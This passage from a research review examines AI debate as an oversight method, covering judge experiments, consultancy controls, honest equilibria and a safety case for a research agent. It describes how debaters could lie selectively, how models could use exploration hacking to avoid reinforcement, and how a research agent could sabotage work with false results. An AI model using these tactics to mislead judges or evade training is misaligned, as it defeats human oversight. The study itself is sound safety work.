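The changes of mind are more informative than the averages. In debate, 19 of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer switched to the right one, and only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer abandoned it. In consultancy, people switched at about the same rate in both directions, with 16 of 39 going from wrong to right and 18 of 41 from right to wrong. Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57% to 73%, the largest increase for any format with a single judge.

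Even without verified quotations, people moved towards the correct answer, but they only reached 57.6%, which is close to guessing. The final figures for debate and consultancy differ by 9 points, with a standard error of about 8, so the evidence for debate comes from how people changed their answers rather than from those figures.

Pooling judgements again improved accuracy. When the researchers grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

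On the same subjects, debate helped some model judges and hurt others. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The other commercial models showed no significant change, although Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The models probably knew many of the facts from their training data, so people, who knew less, had more to gain. Even after its decline, Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often than the people whom debate had helped.

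Rahman and colleagues also found model judges that were more accurate than people. After a debate, models that imitated the participants' backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the participants themselves and 69.8% for models that didn't imitate them. Measuring a model's accuracy as a judge, or how debate changes it, is therefore an unreliable substitute for measuring a person's. A developer who wants to know how trained debaters affect human judges will have to test those debaters on people.

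## Whether the contrast with consultancy shows an honest equilibrium

In the 2024 reading experiments, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants did not. This could suggest that competition rewards the truth. On that reading, truthful arguments won because debaters faced an opponent, since the questions, judges and underlying models were much the same in both formats. Selection and training favour whatever wins the judge's verdict. If the truth's advantage grows as debaters improve, further training should keep increasing it until the debaters reach an honest equilibrium, where each side's best strategy is to argue for the truth.

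The researchers' own claims are more modest. Khan and colleagues described their results as encouraging evidence that debate could align models without an answer key. Arnesen and colleagues treated a positive trend as evidence that debate will keep producing truth-seeking behaviour in more advanced systems. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues called rising accuracy "some evidence" that debate meets a key goal of scalable oversight. Their results fell short of what they would count as strong evidence, which was judges doing significantly better with a debate than alone, and even as well as judges who could read the article.

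### What an equilibrium requires

Even when judges are usually right, a trend can't show that the models are at an equilibrium, because it compares only strategies they already use, and either side might do better with another.

Suppose two equally skilled debaters can each choose which answer to defend, and each wins half the time when both defend the same one. When they defend opposite answers, the true answer wins on 79 of 100 questions. If the first debater always tells the truth, the second wins 50 questions by doing the same and 21 by always lying. But if the second debater can predict which 21 questions the judge will get wrong, it can lie on those and tell the truth on the other 79. It then wins all 21 and about half of the rest, or about 60.5 in total.

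If the true side wins a fraction A of debates, this selective lying gains (1 − A)/2 over honesty. If A rises from 75% to 79%, about the size of the improvement Arnesen's team found, the gain falls from 12.5 percentage points to 10.5, so debaters still have an incentive to lie. Khan's and Arnesen's teams assigned the answers, so they could not observe whether debaters would learn to lie selectively.

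### A rising curve can turn

Accuracy can rise early in training and fall later. In the 2026 mathematics experiments of Kenton and colleagues, a proposer that had to satisfy only the judge solved more problems for a while, then fewer. Anyone who had stopped at the peak would have seen only the rise, although the judge was getting worse at telling right answers from wrong ones throughout. Accuracy can also fall when there is an opponent. In Wells's four-turn debates, judge accuracy dropped sharply after about 50 training steps.

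Nobody knows where on such a curve the reading experiments stopped. Arnesen's final debater beat its starting version 82.5% of the time, but that does not show how far either version is from optimal play. Obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find, may appear only when debaters are much stronger. In a forum comment, Irving wrote that oversight experiments since the original debate paper have been too underpowered to detect the problem. The lack of obfuscation in their transcripts is therefore weak evidence that training will not produce it. Irving hopes for more experiments with human participants and for datasets designed to probe obfuscated arguments.

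The gains in the reading experiments may also have come from debaters learning to quote more. A story contains a limited number of relevant passages, so once both debaters have found the best ones for their side, any further rise in accuracy has to come from better arguments. On the 2024 tasks where debaters had nothing to quote that the judge couldn't already see, judge accuracy hardly changed with the debaters' skill.

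The theory of debate relies on refutation. Arnesen and colleagues expected better debaters to lead judges to more accurate verdicts, as long as the debaters' skill at refuting arguments grew along with their general skill at making them. They found little evidence that refutation affected the judge's decisions, so the rise in accuracy does not confirm that the two skills grew together.

The rise in accuracy is still informative because, as the same team points out, a trick that works equally well for true and false claims should not make the judge more accurate. The debaters must have learned something that helped the true side more. Quoting the story better would help the true side more because the story supports the true answer, even if neither debater ever exposes a lie.

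### A steady judge may be enough

Debate could also be useful without raising judge accuracy. If a developer uses the judge's verdict as a reward, correct work has to earn more on average than incorrect work. Suppose each approval earns a reward of 1, and the judge approves 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones. Replacing a wrong solution with a correct one then raises the proposer's expected reward by 0.6. If both approval rates stay the same throughout training, the proposer keeps this incentive to improve even though the judge never becomes more accurate. If the proposer learns to get 80% of its wrong solutions approved, the gain falls to 0.1, which leaves little incentive to solve more problems.

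This is why Kenton and colleagues looked for a judge that remained reliable under training and did not expect its accuracy to rise. By their standard, unchanged accuracy can be a success. Accuracy that stays high may be more useful than accuracy that rises but is still low.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues also argue that debate should still be useful without a rising trend in judge accuracy if judges are well calibrated, or at least if debaters cannot mislead them into being confidently wrong. Such judges would remain unsure about some questions, and a developer could decline to rely on those verdicts. The original debate proposal was more ambitious because it treated a debater's failure to refute an opponent as reliable proof of the opponent's position.

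Steady judgement does not prove an honest equilibrium either, because a judge can remain reliable while one of the players is dishonest. In the mathematics experiments, the proposer levelled off at about 75% accuracy, short of the 77% it reached when trained on true answers, and Kenton and colleagues cannot explain why. By then the critic had learned to attack nearly every solution, including correct ones.

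### What the contrast with consultancy adds

Consultancy is a poor control for the effect of an opponent because it differs from debate in several other ways.

The ceiling on consultancy explains part of the fall in accuracy that Khan's team saw, because their judge nearly always agreed with the strongest consultants. It does not explain why accuracy stayed flat, well below the ceiling, in Arnesen's study, where the judge was much harder to persuade.

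Consultancy also looks worse than ordinary advice when the consultant must defend an assigned answer. Weak judges did better in open consultancy than in open debate, although a judge can do well in open consultancy just by deferring to a model that is usually right. Judges in open debate followed the model's choice less often. Kenton and colleagues conclude that these judges' verdicts would be less likely to reinforce the model's mistakes in training, an advantage that a comparison of overall accuracy can miss.

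Double consultancy is a better control because the judge hears both cases. It closed most of the accuracy gap with debate, but Arnesen and colleagues report that judge accuracy did not rise with the consultants' skill as it did with the debaters'.

Those consultants had trained to win a judge's approval without a rival, so double consultancy tested them in a format they had never practised. The one-speech debates were a fairer test, because those debaters had trained against a rival whose speeches they never saw. The one-speech debaters helped the judge as much as debaters who could reply, so the benefit of training apparently came from having the judge compare the two cases.

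In the contrast with consultancy, a model seems to learn more useful arguments when it has to beat a rival case than when it only has to win approval. That is a narrower conclusion than an honest equilibrium. The evidence also comes mainly from one small model, and the same team's earlier tests with larger models did not show the difference.

### More direct tests

Stable win rates cannot show that training has reached an equilibrium. A debater always wins half the time against a copy of itself, whether or not training has reached one. The win rate between a proposer and a critic can change because their roles differ, but a stable rate may mean that both are improving at the same pace.

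The players could also be cycling through old strategies. If a critic loses the ability to expose an old trick, the proposer can return to it. Each new version may then beat the opponent's previous version, while the win rate between current versions stays about the same.

Other tests could provide stronger evidence, and researchers have already run some of them in part.

| Test | What it could reveal | Evidence so far |
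|---|---|---|
| Matches between earlier and later versions | Whether either player is still improving, or both are cycling | Kenton and colleagues (2026), for nearby versions in mathematics |
| Training only the side that argues falsely | Whether self-play missed a more effective way to lie | Only partial tests, with critics |
| Judges that played no part in training | Whether the debater's success depends on one judge's weaknesses | Arnesen and colleagues, with GPT-4o |
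| Long training with a fixed judge | Whether judge performance eventually falls | Steady in one mathematics experiment, but worse in another |
| Tasks without verifiable quotations | Whether the gains need evidence that the judge can trust | Mixed results on tasks with known answers |

#### Earlier against later versions

Kenton and colleagues ran such matches for a debate with a 100-word limit on critiques, pairing each player with opponents saved 5% earlier and 5% later in training. After about the first 40% of training, neither player consistently gained on the other.

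These matches are better evidence of an equilibrium than a stable win rate is, because they make it less likely that both players were still improving quickly. They also fit the proposer's accuracy, which levelled off at about the 40% mark. But every opponent came from the same training run, so the matches could not show whether a tactic that neither player had tried would have won.

Versions only 5% apart may also be too similar to reveal a slow cycle. Matching the final players against much earlier ones would be a stronger check. If an early proposer beat the final critic more often than later proposers did, the critic had probably lost the ability to answer something it once handled well.

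#### Training only the liar

A more demanding test would freeze the honest debater and train only its opponent, which argues for the false answer. Suppose the honest debater wins 79% of debates when self-play ends. If it still wins about 79% after the opponent has trained for much longer, its strategy is hard to exploit. If its win rate falls to 55%, the opponent has found better arguments that self-play missed.

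If the honest debater's lead fell after only the liar was trained, that would not by itself disprove an honest equilibrium, because the honest debater had no chance to adapt. The experimenters would then have to freeze the liar and train the honest debater. The case for an honest equilibrium would be much stronger if the honest debater recovered its lead and further rounds of alternating training stopped producing gains for the liar. It would be weaker if each round of training the liar permanently reduced the lead.

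Khan's and Arnesen's teams did not run this test. In the mathematics experiments, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic against fixed solutions, but they used the true answers to reward it for correct verdicts, so they measured how well it could help the judge, not how well it could deceive one. The Arcadia team ran a less demanding version by selecting critiques separately from solutions. Choosing the strongest of ten critiques made no detectable difference to the proposer's accuracy, but training could optimize critiques much more strongly.

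#### New judges and longer training

Arnesen's debaters were also persuasive to GPT-4o, but the same false argument may persuade both GPT-4o and the original judge. It is more important to measure whether a new judge, preferably a person or a model from another developer, also becomes more accurate as the debaters improve.

In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the outcome of long training depended on the rules. The judge remained reliable when critiques had a word limit, but without one the critic soon won almost every time. An equilibrium belongs to one particular game, including its judge and speech limits. If the unlimited game was approaching an equilibrium, it was one in which the critic won whether or not the solution was correct. Evidence that honesty wins under one set of rules therefore does not show that it wins in debate generally.

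#### Tasks without quotations or known answers

Mathematics problems have no hidden text to quote, but researchers can check the answers. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the benefits of debate extend to tasks without checkable answers, such as open-ended research, summaries of long documents and decisions that involve value judgements. They warn that judges may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones in these areas.

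A year earlier, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) had recommended experiments that simulate the future gap in ability between people and superhuman AI, using both language models and human participants. It also recommended applying debate and similar methods to tasks on which AI could surpass people. The mathematics experiments follow only part of these recommendations. The judge was weaker than the trained proposer, but both were Gemini models with similar designs and training data. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that people judging a superhuman system might fail in different ways.

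### What a safety case would need

Buhl and colleagues explain what a developer would have to establish before relying on debate. They sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre and sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers.

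The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that fraction small while the agent is in use.
4. That many mistakes cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The trend in judge accuracy does little to support the claim that the debaters have reached an equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues want a proof that models with realistic computing power could play at the equilibrium, and evidence that further training no longer produces much improvement. Such a plateau would show only a local equilibrium, where training can no longer find a better strategy nearby. The developer would also have to show that no strategy elsewhere is much better.

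The main danger here is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so training never reinforces it. For example, both debaters might withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Their win rates would be stable and later versions would not beat earlier ones, even though neither debater was using its best strategy.

Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to look for exploration hacking. A developer could train another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring, or use best-of-N with a trusted model to estimate what the debaters should be able to find. It could also freeze one player and keep training the other. If the frozen player's reward does not fall significantly, that is evidence against exploration hacking. Nobody yet knows how to obtain a robust guarantee, and Buhl and colleagues call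 this a major gap in their argument.

The second claim is closer to what the debate experiments measure. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an impractical process in which judges examine every possible argument and counterargument. The developer would need to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and that the process usually finds the truth. The first condition could fail because of obfuscated arguments, and the second because human judges make predictable errors. Trial debates with people could measure some of those errors, but good results on mathematics may not carry over to questions without known answers.

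Some truths may also be hard to defend step by step, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which project is promising. A debater might support a false conclusion by using a word in different senses in different parts of an argument, and each part could look correct to a judge who never saw the others. Whether the debate game has an honest equilibrium would then still depend on whether it rewards the right answers.

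The last two claims allow for some mistakes. Suppose no single decision can cause a loss greater than ρ, and k decisions pass before each round of retraining. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, grows at most in proportion to ρk√T. The bound on the average loss per decision is then proportional to ρk/√T, so making 100 times as many decisions reduces it to a tenth. This would offer little protection if one false answer could cause a disaster.

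Buhl and colleagues do not think a strong safety argument of this kind is possible yet, though they hope better methods will make one possible. They cite the reading experiments as evidence that debate improves accuracy when debaters have more information than the judge. In 2025, they noted that this benefit had not extended to tasks where the difference in information was small or absent.

A debate that leads the judge to the right answer may still be unsafe, because it might also leave them with a misleading view of something else. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), debaters can affect how a person interprets true evidence by choosing what to include and how to present it. Buhl and colleagues recognise a similar problem in research papers, where debate about whether a paper contains false claims may miss statements that are true but misleading.

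How much this matters depends partly on how capable future systems become compared with their judges. *Transcript* (2026), by the LessWrong user gustaf, transcribes a 90-minute debate from August 2026 between Irving, now chief scientist at the organisation Resolution, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment. When they listed their disagreements at the start, Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, the problem of aligning AI far more capable than people, to be beyond current institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled with his hand that he strongly disagreed.

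The experiments so far cannot settle that dispute, because none of them tested debaters vastly more capable than their judges. The safety case Irving helped write also covers only a slightly superhuman system. One of its assumptions is that the system is not capable enough to manipulate its own training by predicting how each update will change it.
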